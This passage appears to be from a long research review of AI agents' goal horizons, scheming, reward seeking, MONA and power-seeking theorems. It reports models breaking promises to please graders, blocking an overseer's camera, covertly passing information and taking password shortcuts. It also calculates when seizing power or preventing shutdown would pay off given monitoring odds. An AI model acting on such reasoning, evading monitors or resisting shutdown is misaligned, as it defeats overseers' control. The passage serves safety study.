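These results bear on the worry that a steadier agent is harder to redirect. Qwen3-235B and the standard Claude Sonnet 4.5 held out against 30 steps of pressure and then failed to change when their instructions did. Both results could come from a habit of continuing the behavior already in their context. GPT-5.1 was the steadiest model in the stock simulation, and it switched promptly when the system prompt changed, but it was less likely to take a new goal from a user. When a user message contradicted the system prompt, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini followed the system prompt in every run, while both Gemini versions and the standard Claude Sonnet 4.5 mostly did what the user asked.

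Menon and colleagues also tried an emergency-room simulation, in which the agent must put insured patients ahead of uninsured ones despite pressure to treat the sickest first. They measured drift as the fraction of possible misorderings present in the queue. After a goal switch and a handover from GPT-4o-mini, only Qwen3-235B and the standard Gemini 2.5 Flash failed to recover fully. Menon and colleagues think the other models recovered mainly because sorting a queue is simpler than trading. It may also help that patients leave the queue as doctors see them, which removes some of the misorderings left over from the old goal.

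Outside simulations, goals more often change because users change their minds. An agent with a low success rate after such a change may be stuck on the old request, or it may just be bad at the new one. *Beyond Oracle Communication* (2026) proposes a measure called staleness to separate the two. Staleness is how often the agent's final answer would have satisfied the old request, among failed runs in which the change altered the correct answer. *When Users Change Their Mind*, a 2026 study of web-browsing agents, compared agents that were told about a change with agents that were not. When the user retracted something, the uninformed agents still did relatively well on the final request, so success after a retraction is weak evidence that an agent has dropped any part of the old request.

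### Consistent and inconsistent errors

A few dozen quarters of trading is a short run by current standards. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey, discusses Vending-Bench, a simulated vending-machine business with runs of more than 20 million tokens. Capable models usually made a profit, but every model had some runs in which it fell into a loop and rarely recovered. These breakdowns weren't clearly connected to the context window filling up. An agent caught in such a loop isn't usefully pursuing any goal.

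If most failures are like this, there is less reason to expect AI systems to pursue a wrong goal steadily for months. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tried to measure how much of a model's error is consistent. They gave each model the same task at least 30 times and divided its error into two parts:

Error = Bias² + Variance

Bias is the error in the model's average result, and variance is how much the results differ from one attempt to the next. The main measure, error-incoherence, is the variance divided by the total error. It is 0 if a model always makes the same mistake and 1 if its errors come entirely from inconsistency.

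For coding, they applied this to the tests that check each repair. Suppose a test passes in 24 of 30 attempts. The error is 0.2, the squared bias is 0.2² = 0.04, and the variance is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, so error-incoherence is 0.16/0.2 = 0.8. For a single test, error-incoherence always equals the pass rate, so a test that fails all 30 times gives 0, even if the agent wrote 30 different faulty repairs. Low error-incoherence on coding tasks is therefore poor evidence that an agent was aiming at the same wrong thing each time.

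Errors by Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 models were less consistent on problems where the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. This held for science questions, coding and questions about AI safety. Harder problems take longer, so Hägele and colleagues also split the attempts at each problem into a longer half and a shorter half. The longer attempts were about as accurate on average, but their errors were much less consistent. Raising the reasoning setting made errors slightly more consistent for every model except Claude Sonnet 4.

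Averaging several answers helped more, because it divides the variance by the number of answers without changing the bias. If bias and variance contribute equally to the error of a single answer, error-incoherence is 0.5 for one answer and 0.2 for an average of four. But averaging can't undo an action the agent has already taken, such as deleting a file.

Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors on easy questions, but on the hardest questions their errors were just as inconsistent as those of smaller models, or slightly more so. Hägele and colleagues also trained small networks, with 47,000 to 5 million parameters, to imitate a procedure that moves step by step toward the minimum of a function. As the networks grew, bias fell faster than variance. They interpret this as the networks learning the right objective before learning to pursue it reliably.

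They conclude that future failures may look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a goal nobody trained for, though badly chosen training objectives could still produce consistent errors. One of the researchers, Sohl-Dickstein (2023), had earlier suggested that smarter entities behave less coherently, based on a small survey in which people ranked animals, organisations, humans and AI models.

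In a LessWrong post criticising the paper, *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, the user RobertM objected that its measure of incoherence, the share of error due to variance, doesn't show how large the error is. A model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 would count as almost perfectly "incoherent" while making hardly any mistakes. RobertM also thought that the results on model size tend to go against the paper's conclusion and cannot support predictions about superintelligence. Sohl-Dickstein apologised for overstatements in the accompanying blog post but defended the paper. He replied that the model in RobertM's example would still be safer, because any wrong goal it pursued would vary between instances and over time.

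That reply seems too strong, because variance across separate attempts doesn't show whether an agent changes course *within* an attempt. Thirty copies could each pursue a different wrong goal all night. One commenter on RobertM's post offers a better defence, arguing that a capable agent with a wrong goal would know the best way to achieve it and would usually do the same thing each time, so inconsistent errors are some evidence against such a goal. Another commenter answers that the best strategy is sometimes to randomise, as in many competitive games.

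*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* questions the finding about length, which Sohl-Dickstein calls extremely robust. A long chain of plausible reasoning may be able to justify more of the possible answers than a short one, which could be a property of the questions rather than the models. The correlation would still hold but would reveal less about how models fail. *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* guesses that models mostly lose track of relevant information as the context grows, which would resemble the forgotten instructions that OpenAI found in a long-running model. It suggests repeating that information just before the decision to see whether the error disappears.

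Even if the finding about length holds up, it is only weak evidence against open-ended goals. Hägele and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs a well-defined correct answer, which limits what it can measure about open-ended or hidden goals. If the test agent and the project agent were equally skilled, they would have the same error-incoherence on a coding benchmark, just as they would have the same METR time horizon.

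## How training shapes the horizon of a goal

The same training could produce all three agents from the overnight job. Suppose an AI company trains coding models on runs of up to an hour and rewards them at the end of each run if the tests pass. A model that wants only the current tests to pass and a model that wants the whole project to thrive forever both earn the reward, because it doesn't depend on what they want to happen the next day.

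In his 2023 report *Scheming AIs*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith examines when training might produce the second kind of model. His main concern is scheming, in which a model behaves well during training as part of a plan to gain power for itself or other AIs later. A schemer needs a goal that extends beyond the episode, so Carlsmith first defines "episode".

### Two meanings of "episode"

The *intuitive episode* is the natural-seeming unit that developers choose to call an episode, such as a game of chess or a conversation with a user. They give the reward at its end. The *incentivised episode* is the period after an action such that training actively penalises a model for ignoring consequences within it. If training runs from 1 January to 1 July, this period can't exceed six months, because no weight update can depend on anything that happens after 1 July. It may be far shorter, and developers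 can't find out its length just by choosing what to call an episode.

Carlsmith's main example is a model that learns to collect as many gold coins as possible in ten minutes. It might learn the goal "get coins in the next ten minutes" or the goal "get coins over all time". If the model never has a chance to give up coins now for more coins later, both goals produce the same behaviour and reward. Which goal it learns then depends on something else, such as which is simpler for the network to represent. In a loosely similar way, evolution has never selected anyone for the effects of their actions a trillion years from now, yet some people care about the very distant future.

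A longer-term goal might even earn more reward within the ten minutes, for example if leaving out the time limit frees some of the network's capacity for finding coins. Carlsmith accepts that training then pushes towards the longer-term goal, but he still classes it as a beyond-episode goal because coins collected after the ten minutes never affected an update.

A commenter on Carlsmith's text on the Alignment Forum argues that the second concept is confused, because Carlsmith writes as if training, by definition, doesn't directly push a model to care about later events. According to the commenter, a definition can settle which events cause the updates, but not what the updates encourage. Suppose researchers could read a network's internals perfectly and rewarded any pattern that showed concern for events after some time *t*. Nothing after *t* would affect the reward, yet training would strongly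 encourage long-term goals. Something similar could happen by accident if models that score well tend to have longer-term goals. The commenter suggests the name "incentivizing episode" instead.

This objection seems right. From the length of the incentivised episode, we can work out which consequences could have influenced training, but we can't rule out that a model has goals about later ones. For that, we need to know which goals tend to accompany high reward.

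### One coin today or ten tomorrow

Even the narrower question of which consequences training responds to can be hard to answer. Carlsmith imagines an agent that makes one choice a day, where the developers call each day an episode. The agent can take a reward of 1 for itself or give a reward of 10 to the next day's agent. Over 30 days, an agent that always takes collects 30, while one that always gives collects 290, because it receives a gift every day except the first. But on any single day, taking earns 1 more than giving, whatever happened the day before.

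Policy gradient methods, a standard family of reinforcement learning algorithms, make an action more likely the more reward follows it. Suppose half of all days begin with a gift, and today's choice is unrelated to yesterday's. If each action gets credit only for the same day's reward, the average reward is 5 after giving and 6 after taking, so the agent learns to take. The gift raises both averages equally, so in this simple case the days that begin with a gift don't reinforce the policy that led to them, a possibility Carlsmith raises.

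A small change to the scoring reverses the result. If an action also gets credit for the next day's reward, multiplied by a discount factor γ, giving is worth 10γ and taking is worth 1. The agent then learns to give whenever γ is above 0.1. The developers might still call a day an episode, but the incentivised episode would now be at least two days long.

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, tested several algorithms on a similar dilemma with different rewards:

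| | Takes today | Gives today |
|---|---|---|
| Took yesterday | −0.5 | −1 |
| Gave yesterday | 0.5 | 0 |

Krueger and colleagues trained agents to choose each day between giving and taking. Taking always earns 0.5 more that day than giving, but an agent that always takes averages −0.5 a day, while one that always gives averages 0. The researchers set the discount factor to zero, so the agents were supposed to ignore the future. With a basic policy gradient method, the agents almost always learned to take.

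Population-based training, which trains many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth, often had the opposite result. Each learner's own updates didn't count future reward, but with large populations and frequent replacement, the learners often ended up giving. One reason is that replacement can be based on results over a longer period. That can't be the only reason, because the effect also appeared when replacement happened after every step. Krueger and colleagues suggest that a learner that gives today probably gave yesterday too, so it tends to have a higher reward today and is less likely to be replaced.

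Q-learning, which estimates the reward for each action and usually picks the action with the higher estimate, sometimes learned to give for a related reason. If the agent were equally likely to have given or taken the day before, taking would earn 0 on average and giving would earn −0.5. But an agent that mostly repeats itself usually takes after taking, which earns −0.5, and gives after giving, which earns 0. This can bring the two estimates close together and keep the agent giving. It happened in 10 of 30 runs, and only when the researchers started the agent with a memory of a bad result from taking and a first day that followed a day of giving. Without such a start, the agent always learned to take.

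Krueger and colleagues could largely remove the effect by moving each learner to another copy of the environment after every step, so that a different learner benefited from its action. The same method didn't work in their simulation of a news recommender, where population-based training had made users' interests change faster and further.

These agents were tiny, and the policy gradient learner in the dilemma had only one adjustable number. The experiments are better evidence that a training method can unintentionally reward long-term behaviour than evidence about how often this happens in language models. Carlsmith gives one example from language models, which learn to predict text one token at a time. As he understands it, training also encourages a transformer to prepare for later tokens, because the computation it does at one token can help it predict them. Treating each token as a separate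 episode would miss this incentive. He also mentions that researchers add another layer of selection when they try many algorithms and keep the best, although he expects it to be much weaker than gradient descent, the process that adjusts the weights.

### How a goal could outgrow its training

Carlsmith describes two ways a model could acquire a beyond-episode goal. They differ in how they relate to *training-gaming*, which means doing well in training as a means to something else, such as avoiding changes to one's goals.

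In the first case, the goal arises for reasons unrelated to training-gaming. The main argument for expecting this is that goals don't come with time limits by default. A model trained to solve maths problems in five minutes may simply learn the goal of getting the problem solved, and that goal needn't expire after five minutes. The model may also learn a limit in the wrong units. If it always has 100 clicks to finish a task, it may learn to stay within a number of clicks, which could take a few minutes in training and several days with a slow user. Or it may begin with a mix of habits and impulses and later organise them into an explicit goal with no time limit. Carlsmith doubts that capable models must reflect on themselves in this way, and notes that reflective people often still choose short-term goals.

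The main argument against expecting training to produce longer-term goals is that a model that acts on them tends to get less reward. If a model has five minutes to work on a maths problem and spends them writing a letter that urges the world to solve it within the next century, it gets a low score. Trainers can also create such conflicts deliberately, for example by offering a coin-collecting model more coins later if it gives up coins now, and penalising it if it accepts.

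This works best before the model has *situational awareness*, meaning it understands that it is in training and how training works. After that, a model that wants coins over all time may turn the offer down, because training would change its goal if it accepted, and it would then get fewer coins in the long run. A refusal therefore no longer shows that the model's goal is short-term.

In the second way, the model acquires a long-term goal *because* such a goal leads to training-gaming. Suppose a model that is supposed to help with science also has a goal of satisfying its curiosity during the episode, and this lowers its reward. Training could remove that goal, or it could extend the goal far into the future, so that the model does its assigned work well now in order to be free to explore later.

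Extending a goal's horizon is difficult because gradient descent makes tiny changes, each of which has to raise the reward. Making the model's curiosity last slightly longer probably wouldn't raise the reward if training could still alter the model within that time. Carlsmith compares this to a man who mainly wants to spend time with his family. No tiny adjustment to his synapses seems likely to make him care most about the distant future. But Carlsmith doesn't rule this out, because people have poor intuitions about what many small improvements can achieve, as they once did about the evolution of eyes.

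The first way looks more likely, since it only requires that a goal form without a limit and that training not remove it. For example, the developer's coding agent could simply learn the goal of producing working software, with every training run ending before it mattered whether that meant passing tonight's test or working in next year's release.

Carlsmith thinks that longer training episodes make beyond-episode goals somewhat more likely. He considers a model whose rewards depend on what happens up to a month after each action. This model would have more practice at reasoning about distant consequences and would understand them better. He also has a hunch that a model used to caring about a whole month would more readily drop the time limit altogether, but says he can't justify it. The basic argument against beyond-episode goals applies equally to five-minute and month-long episodes, because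 a month is no closer to "over all time" than five minutes is.

### Reward for this run or for every run

Training might also give a model the goal of getting reward itself, and the scope of that goal depends on which rewards it includes. An *on-episode reward seeker* pursues only the reward for its current run. A *beyond-episode reward seeker* might pursue reward for every instance with the same weights, which would give it reasons to cooperate with other instances and to influence later runs.

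The difference depends largely on what the model regards as itself. In Carlsmith's dilemma, an agent that thinks of tomorrow's agent as itself would give up 1 to receive 10. Much of the text that language models learn from refers to an AI system by its model name, as if all its instances were one individual, and some developers then train a consistent character into the model. Both could lead a model to identify with its weights rather than with a single instance. However, Claude Opus 4.6 has occasionally expressed concern about a conversation ending, which is slight evidence that it partly identifies with the individual instance.

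Training penalises the broader goal only when one episode can affect another. For instance, a developer might reward a model for completing a task and then, in a separate episode, for admitting any cheating. A beyond-episode reward seeker might hide its cheating so that the developer doesn't close a loophole that later instances could use, and it would then lose the reward for honesty. Or if several instances work on one codebase and each is rewarded for its own part, an instance that stops to help another will score lower. Most current training seems to keep episodes separate, so this pressure is weak. It would increase if developers trained more agents in teams.

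Under such pressure, the model's goal might shrink to the current run. This could take only a small change to the weights, because the two kinds of reward seeker share nearly everything except their notion of self. Alternatively, the model might keep its broader goal and avoid acting on it during training, which researchers call *goal-guarding*. A reward seeker already tracks how it is graded, so it has some of the knowledge this requires. But it also has more opportunities to act on its broader goal than a model whose goal is, say, to make paperclips, because chances to raise the reward of other runs come up all the time in training. Each one it takes lowers its reward on the current run.

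Two other considerations make the broader goal more likely. A goal-guarding model has a reason to look good in safety tests because deployment would serve its goal, while a model that seeks reward only within the episode gains nothing from deployment and may get caught. A model's goal could also broaden after training, for example through notes that one instance leaves for the next.

Based on these points, one tentative forecast from 2026 for reward seekers in the near future gives 55% to on-episode reward seekers, 25% to beyond-episode ones that guard their goals, and 20% to beyond-episode ones that don't. The two beyond-episode kinds together get 45%. These percentages are judgements rather than measurements, and they apply only to models that seek reward.

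### Evidence that training produces reward seekers

When the grader rewards the intended behaviour, a model whose goal is a high grade behaves the same as one whose goal is to do what its developers intended. To tell them apart, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues changed what models believed about their graders (*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, 2026). They trained one copy of a model on thousands of invented documents in which the grader prefers one style of code and users prefer another, and a second copy on documents with the preferences swapped. If each copy writes code in the style the grader prefers in its documents, the model is probably trying to please the grader.

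For a feature *f*, such as putting text in double quotes, the measure is

Δ = logit R(grader wants *f*, other party doesn't) − logit R(other party wants *f*, grader doesn't)

where R is how often the feature appears and logit R = log(R / (1 − R)). The logit stops the measure from flattening out when a feature is already very rare or very common. A positive Δ means the model sides with the grader.

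The researchers first checked the method on models they had trained to please the grader, OpenAI's leadership or users. It generally identified the right party, but the model meant to please users slightly favoured the grader on three of the four sets of coding tasks. They then applied the method to four snapshots of OpenAI's o3 from a single reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the preference for the grader grew during the run, while preferences between other parties changed comparatively little. On some individual tasks, the growth was small or uncertain.

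The clearest result is about honesty and comes from a task where the model has to promise a supervisor that it won't use a certain editing tool. The way to finish the task is to break that promise.

| Snapshot of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader supposedly valued finishing | Broke it when the grader supposedly valued honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in the run | 40% | 24% |
| Late in the run | 87% | 9% |

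On the logit scale, the gap rose from about 0.7 to 4.2. In both conditions, the documents described OpenAI's leadership as having the opposite preference to the grader's, so the late snapshot was following the grader's preference over its developer's. A second task, which gave the model an incentive to falsify reports, showed the same pattern.

Højmark and colleagues also tested models that other researchers had trained to cheat on coding tasks. The cheating version of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, shifted towards the grader's preferred style by 86 percentage points on average, compared with 33 for the ordinary version. For Kimi K2.5, the cheating version shifted by 15 points and the ordinary version by 2.

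It isn't clear how general the effect is. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 4 December 2026) reports an attempt to repeat the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published snapshots from before and after this type of training. The effect did not appear. The two studies used different models and training runs, so this doesn't refute the o3 result, but it suggests that reinforcement learning doesn't always make a model care more about its grader.

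The habit may also be limited to certain situations. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes an experiment by Richard Qi and colleagues at Anthropic, who trained a version of Claude on the most flawed training tasks they could find. The model cheated freely on graded tasks. On requests unrelated to hacking or grading, such as help with a terrorist plot, it behaved no worse than the regular model, unless the researchers told it it would be graded and made a grader clearly visible.

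These results don't settle how far ahead the models' goals extend. Højmark and colleagues explain that their measure doesn't distinguish a model that wants a high grade for its own sake from one that wants it to avoid modification and pursue something else later. The late o3 snapshot could be seeking reward only within the current episode, or it could have a goal that extends beyond it.

### Why varied training may favour reward seeking

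Training can spread a trait that nobody rewards. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) demonstrates this with a very simple policy that earns reward only for the quality of its actions. Some of the actions also had a trait that the reward ignored. The trait became more common when it tended to accompany high quality and rarer when it tended to accompany low quality. Training could not create the trait if no action had it.

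They track such changes with the Price equation, which comes from evolutionary biology. In its simplest form, it states that

change in the average trait = Cov(*w*, *z*) / average *w*

where *z* is the amount of the trait, *w* is reproductive success, and Cov is their covariance, a measure of how much they rise and fall together. In training, reward largely determines which behaviours "reproduce". This supports the comment on Carlsmith's definition, because the equation contains only a correlation with success and makes no reference to whether the reward directly concerns the trait. If models with longer goals happened to score better, longer goals would spread, even though nothing after the episode affected the reward.

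Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, develops a more detailed mathematical framework for the pressures that make traits more or less common. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward. *Physics of RL* similarly uses a toy model to show that enough variety can make reward-seeking reasoning dominant by the end of training, even if it is very rare at the start.

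Suppose, for example, that a habit that works in only one kind of task starts with a weight of 100, while reward seeking starts with a weight of 1. Each training update adds 1% to the weight of every strategy that works on the current task. After 1,000 updates on one kind of task, both have grown by the same factor, so the habit is still ahead by 100 to 1. If the 1,000 updates are instead split equally among ten kinds of task, each with its own specialised habit, each habit gets only 100 updates and reaches a weight of about 270. Reward seeking benefits from all 1,000 and reaches about 21,000.

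The example assumes that reward seeking learned on one kind of task carries over completely to the others, and that it earns as much reward as the specialised habits. Real models may not meet either condition. Genuinely trying to do what users want also works on almost all tasks, so training on varied tasks could favour that too, except where the grader rewards something users don't want. The prediction is therefore about how general a strategy is, and a general strategy could have a goal with any time horizon.

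### Rewarding one step at a time

Developers who want a model to raise a company's profit over a year can't run many year-long episodes to train it. Carlsmith notes that they could instead reward the model for short-term actions they judge likely to lead to long-term profit.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) turn this idea into a safety method in *MONA*, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". In ordinary reinforcement learning, the action at step *t* gets credit for its own reward and for later ones:

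r_t + γ r_{t+1} + γ² r_{t+2} + …

This can teach an agent a plan whose early steps look harmless and pay off only later, in a way the developers never wanted. Under MONA, the action gets credit only for

r_t + A_t

where A_t is an overseer's judgement of how useful the action will be in future. The overseer looks ahead, but the agent gains nothing from later rewards. In Carlsmith's dilemma, an overseer who saw the value of tomorrow's gift might award 3 points for giving. The agent would then learn to give, since 3 is more than 1, although tomorrow's reward never affects the update.

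In one of the experiments, a language model writes tests for a program and then writes the program, which has to pass them. Ordinary reinforcement learning taught the model to write easy tests, because these made the second step easier. With MONA, the test-writing step got no credit for the later pass, and the model did not learn to do this. In another experiment, an agent on a small grid pushes boxes into a hole. It is meant to deliver only one, and a camera ends the episode once it detects a delivery. The ordinary agent learned to block the camera with a box so that it could deliver more boxes for extra reward, while the MONA agent did not. In a third experiment, on loan applications, the overseer didn't want the model to use certain information in its second step, but ordinary training led the model to pass that information along secretly in its first.

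A MONA agent earns less measured reward when the extra would come from cheating, as intended, but it also misses good plans that the overseer fails to recognise. For example, an overseer who rated each move in a game of Go by ordinary human standards would discourage a strange move that wins the game fifty moves later. Developers could let the overseer see how the game turned out before rating each move, but the agent would then be learning from later consequences again, and its incentivised episode would become longer.

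Much also depends on what counts as a step. If a coding agent's step is a single command, the overseer has to judge thousands of small actions in one night. If a step is an hour of work, the agent can spend that hour carrying out a plan the overseer may not understand.

MONA limits which consequences can affect training, but the gold coin example still applies, and a model trained one step at a time could form a goal with no time limit. Good oversight might even encourage this. An overseer with excellent judgement would give the same ratings to a coding model that wants each edit approved and to one that wants the project to succeed for years. Carlsmith adds that predictions give less precise feedback than results. Someone who judges a model's plan today may be able to tell that it will probably make the company successful in three years, but not whether it will also do a lot of harm to other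 people.

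## The argument that bounded goals reduce risk

Suppose developers could choose which of the three agents their training produced. The argument for choosing the test agent, or at most the session agent, has five premises. "Power" here means anything that helps an agent achieve its goals, such as money, access or computing capacity.

1. Gaining power costs time now and pays off later.
2. An agent that gives no weight to later outcomes has less reason to pay that cost.
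3. It also has less reason to protect its own deployment or to help other instances.
4. The bound on its goal holds in use.
5. Bounded agents are useful enough that people will choose them.

The argument is that if two agents have the same abilities and differ only in the scope of their goals, the one with bounded goals poses less risk to people. This is a weaker claim than saying that bounded agents are safe.

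### How long power takes to pay off

Imagine an agent that fixes one failing test per step, with N steps left before its goal ends. It could spend ten steps getting control of more machines, fixing nothing in that time, and then fix two tests per step. This pays off only if

2 × (N − 10) > N

which means that more than 20 steps must remain. If a step takes half an hour, an eight-hour night has 16 steps, and the agent does better to get on with fixing tests. An agent with the same job for a week has 336 steps and should go after the machines first.

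Now add a probability *p* that someone notices and stops the agent, so that it fixes nothing at all. The condition becomes

(1 − *p*) × 2 × (N − 10) > N

| Chance of being stopped | Steps that must remain for the attempt to pay |
|---|---|
| 0% | More than 20 |
| 10% | More than 22.5 |
| 30% | More than 35 |
| 40% | More than 60 |
| 50% | It never pays |

At 50%, the left side is N − 10, which is always less than N. Monitoring and short horizons therefore work well together, because raising the chance of getting caught lengthens the horizon an agent needs before the attempt makes sense.

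The calculation also works for an agent that has no deadline but discounts each later step by a factor γ. Doubling its output after ten steps is worthwhile if 2γ¹⁰ > 1, which requires γ above about 0.933. If the agent has a 30% chance of being stopped, γ has to be above about 0.967.

*The advantage of not being open-ended*, an online essay about setting tasks for AI systems, makes the same point with a woodcutter. If he has ten trees to fell, he should stop sharpening his axe when another minute would save only six seconds per tree. If he has one tree and the sharpener is a long walk away, he may do best with a dull axe.

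The figures depend heavily on how useful the power is. If the machines multiplied the agent's output by ten instead of two, trying to acquire them would raise its expected output whenever more than 12.5 steps remained, even with a 50% chance of being stopped. Larger multipliers lower the threshold toward ten steps but never below it, because the agent has to finish acquiring the machines before the time limit. So a time limit reliably protects against this only if it is shorter than the time the agent needs to gain the power.

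Some kinds of power take almost no time to gain. Suppose the overnight agent has a 90% chance of getting the test to pass, and a password it has come across would raise this to 99%. Copying the password takes a second, and using it improves the agent's odds whether its goal covers one night or all of time. The risk of being stopped would deter the agent only if it were above about 9%. The first premise is therefore plausible for building up resources but false for shortcuts like this one, which agents with bounded tasks have taken in practice.

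### The power-seeking theorems

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) is the best-known formal work on whether agents seek power. It analyses small worlds with a fixed set of states to find which actions are best for most of the reward functions an agent might have. In its main example, an agent chooses once between a left-hand room, a right-hand room and a shutdown state that it can never leave. Each room has two states that the agent can move between. The agent can also stay indefinitely in either state of the right-hand room, but in only one state of the left-hand room.

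They define the power of a state *s* as

Power(*s*, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V*(*s*, γ) − R(*s*)]

V* is the highest total discounted reward an agent could get starting from *s*, and E is the average over possible reward functions. The formula subtracts R(*s*), the reward for the state the agent is already in, because the agent has no control over it. The factor in front keeps the result from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. If every state's reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1, the power of the shutdown state is 1/2, and that of a state in the right-hand room is 2/3, the average of the larger of two such numbers.

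The theorems compare each reward function with versions of it that rearrange the same rewards among the states. Whenever a reward function makes the left-hand room best, swapping the two rooms' rewards gives one that makes the right-hand room best. The reverse doesn't always hold, because the right-hand room has an extra option. In this sense, most reward functions make it best to keep more options open.

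The result about shutdown depends on how much weight the agent gives to future rewards. Turner and colleagues note that, with random rewards, an agent with γ = 0, which counts only the next state, is equally likely to find either room best. By the same reasoning, it would choose shutdown one time in three. An agent that maximises its long-run average reward would choose shutdown only about 24% of the time, because shutdown must then yield a higher average than every other pattern of behaviour the agent could settle into. The gap can be far wider in larger worlds. Turner and colleagues give the example of Pac-Man, where dying leads to a single "game over" screen and staying alive leaves thousands of other possibilities.

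This only partly supports the second premise. One of Turner and colleagues' results holds at every discount rate γ, so caring less about the future doesn't always remove the preference for more options. But that result requires an exact symmetry between the options, which few environments have. The result that applies more widely covers only agents that maximise long-run average reward, which are about as far from task-scoped as an agent can be. For agents with γ close to 1, Turner and colleagues only conjecture that the best policies tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others.

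The philosopher David Thorstad doubts that these theorems reveal much about real agents. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad 2026) replaces the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states that the agent can never leave and where it does only harmless things like counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, most reward functions favour going there. Then either designers can make agents harmless by offering them Dreamland, or a sensible agent would see that the sheep-counting states are much alike and value them similarly. In the second case, the number of states is a poor guide to behaviour, which undermines the argument about shutdown too. Thorstad also points out that an agent maximises the reward function it has, not rearranged versions of it.

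Another objection is that an agent may not seek power even if power would be useful to it. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow says that being a billionaire would help him pursue his ends, but he isn't likely to try to become one because he values the time it would take more than the money. Thorstad likewise has many uses for money but says he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. Gallow also calculates what an ideally rational agent with randomly chosen desires would tend to do. He finds a bias towards options that leave less to chance, preserve the agent's desires and allow more choices later, but no general bias towards survival or acquiring resources.

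If these critics are right, agents with open-ended goals are less dangerous than many researchers fear, so bounding their goals would reduce risk by less. Bounded goals would still be less risky than open-ended ones, because Gallow's point about what it takes to become a billionaire applies even more strongly to someone who has only a week to spend the money.

### Quotas, doubt and sudden seizures of power

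A bounded goal can still give an agent endless work. Nick Bostrom imagines an AI whose goal is to make exactly one million paperclips. Like the broomstick with its cauldron, the AI can never be completely sure that it has finished, so it keeps checking and building more equipment for checking. This challenges the second premise, since the agent seeks power for a small job it has already finished.

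People don't usually behave like this, partly because they have other goals and recounting paperclips takes time away from them. An agent with a single goal doesn't have that reason to stop. Other people's objections to its checking also give it little reason to stop, because if it has made the paperclips, shutting it down won't undo that.

A deadline helps more than a quota because it limits how long the excessive checking lasts. It doesn't limit how much checking the agent does at once, so until the deadline the agent may use every machine it can reach to check its count.

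An instruction to finish a task "within the next ten minutes" would be safer than one to finish it "as soon as possible". Gallow gives the example of a superintelligent agent whose only goal is to deliver a quart of milk from the grocery store as soon as possible. Before the delivery, the agent seems to have no reason to gather resources, because that would delay the milk. After the delivery, if it had the slightest doubt that it had succeeded, it could go on checking forever, ready to fetch another quart if it found a mistake.

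A repeating quota might also restrain the agent. Suppose it has to make exactly ten million paperclips every year. If it took over the world's factories to recount this year's paperclips, people might fight back and stop next year's production. After thousands of recounts, that outcome is far more likely than a remaining counting error, so the agent should stop counting. But it stops only because it cares about future years, and a quota that repeats forever is an open-ended goal. With unlimited years ahead, the agent would also have a reason to make its factory impossible to shut down. By the threshold calculation, gaining power can be worthwhile for an agent with so many steps left, even if it takes a very long time.

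An agent might also seize a great deal of power within a single task. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, defines absolute power as the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No expected utility maximiser could be in a better position, whatever its goal, and nearly absolute power is nearly as good. He concludes that most such agents would be inclined to seek that power unless their prospects were already very good or seeking it had very large downsides. His argument doesn't depend on a long horizon, so it could also apply to a fast enough agent whose goal covers only one night.

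Lesser kinds of power are harder to rank. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of situations by power can predict what agents with unknown goals will tend to choose. One version of his example has four possible outcomes. The first option lets the agent rule out any one outcome, leaving a 1/3 chance of each of the others. The second lets it raise the chance of any one outcome to 1/2, leaving a 1/6 chance of each of the others. An agent that is happy with all but one outcome prefers the first option, because it is then certain to be satisfied, rather than having a 5/6 chance. An agent that wants only one outcome prefers the second, because 1/2 is more than 1/3.

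Many assigned tasks give an agent little reason to seize power, because it is already likely to succeed by ordinary means. If the overnight agent already has a 99% chance of getting the test to pass, even absolute power could add only one percentage point. Trying to seize power would lower its odds if the attempt had more than about a 1% chance of failing and ruining the job. But if the task is so hard that the agent has only a 5% chance of succeeding by ordinary means, even an attempt with a 20% chance of working would improve its odds.

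A task's difficulty can therefore matter as much as the goal's duration. One remedy is to give the agent an acceptable way to fail. Suppose its goal assigns 1 to a passing test, 0.5 to an honest report that it couldn't fix the fault, and 0 to a failed attempt to seize power. Working normally then has an expected value of 0.05 × 1 + 0.95 × 0.5, or about 0.53, compared with 0.2 for trying to seize power.

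### Staying switched on

Once the test has passed, the test agent has no reason to care whether the company keeps using, retrains or replaces its model. The main worry about schemers is that they will behave well in safety tests in order to be deployed later, and the test agent has no reason to do that. Carlsmith suggests that a system that cares only about its immediate reward may be best understood as a succession of separate agents, each concerned with a very short period.

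The same reasoning applies to how a model treats other copies of itself. If a developer asks one copy to check another's work, and the checker's goal is task-scoped, it has little reason to hide the other copy's faults, because that copy's later success doesn't advance its goal. The two could still make a deal that benefits both before the task ends. A large team of agents on one shared task would also have good reason to help one another with it.

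The third premise is weakest while the task is under way, because the test agent can't fix the test if someone switches it off before it finishes. The philosopher Elliott Thornley has formalised this worry as a theorem, which Thorstad (2026) sets out and criticises in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*. In the theorem, someone may press a shutdown button, and the agent can make a press more likely, make it less likely, or leave the button alone. Thornley assumes that the agent's preferences are consistent in several standard ways, that it plans by working backwards from what it expects to choose later, and that it cares about interfering with the button only for the results. If such an agent prefers what it expects to happen when nobody presses the button, it will reliably try to prevent a press.

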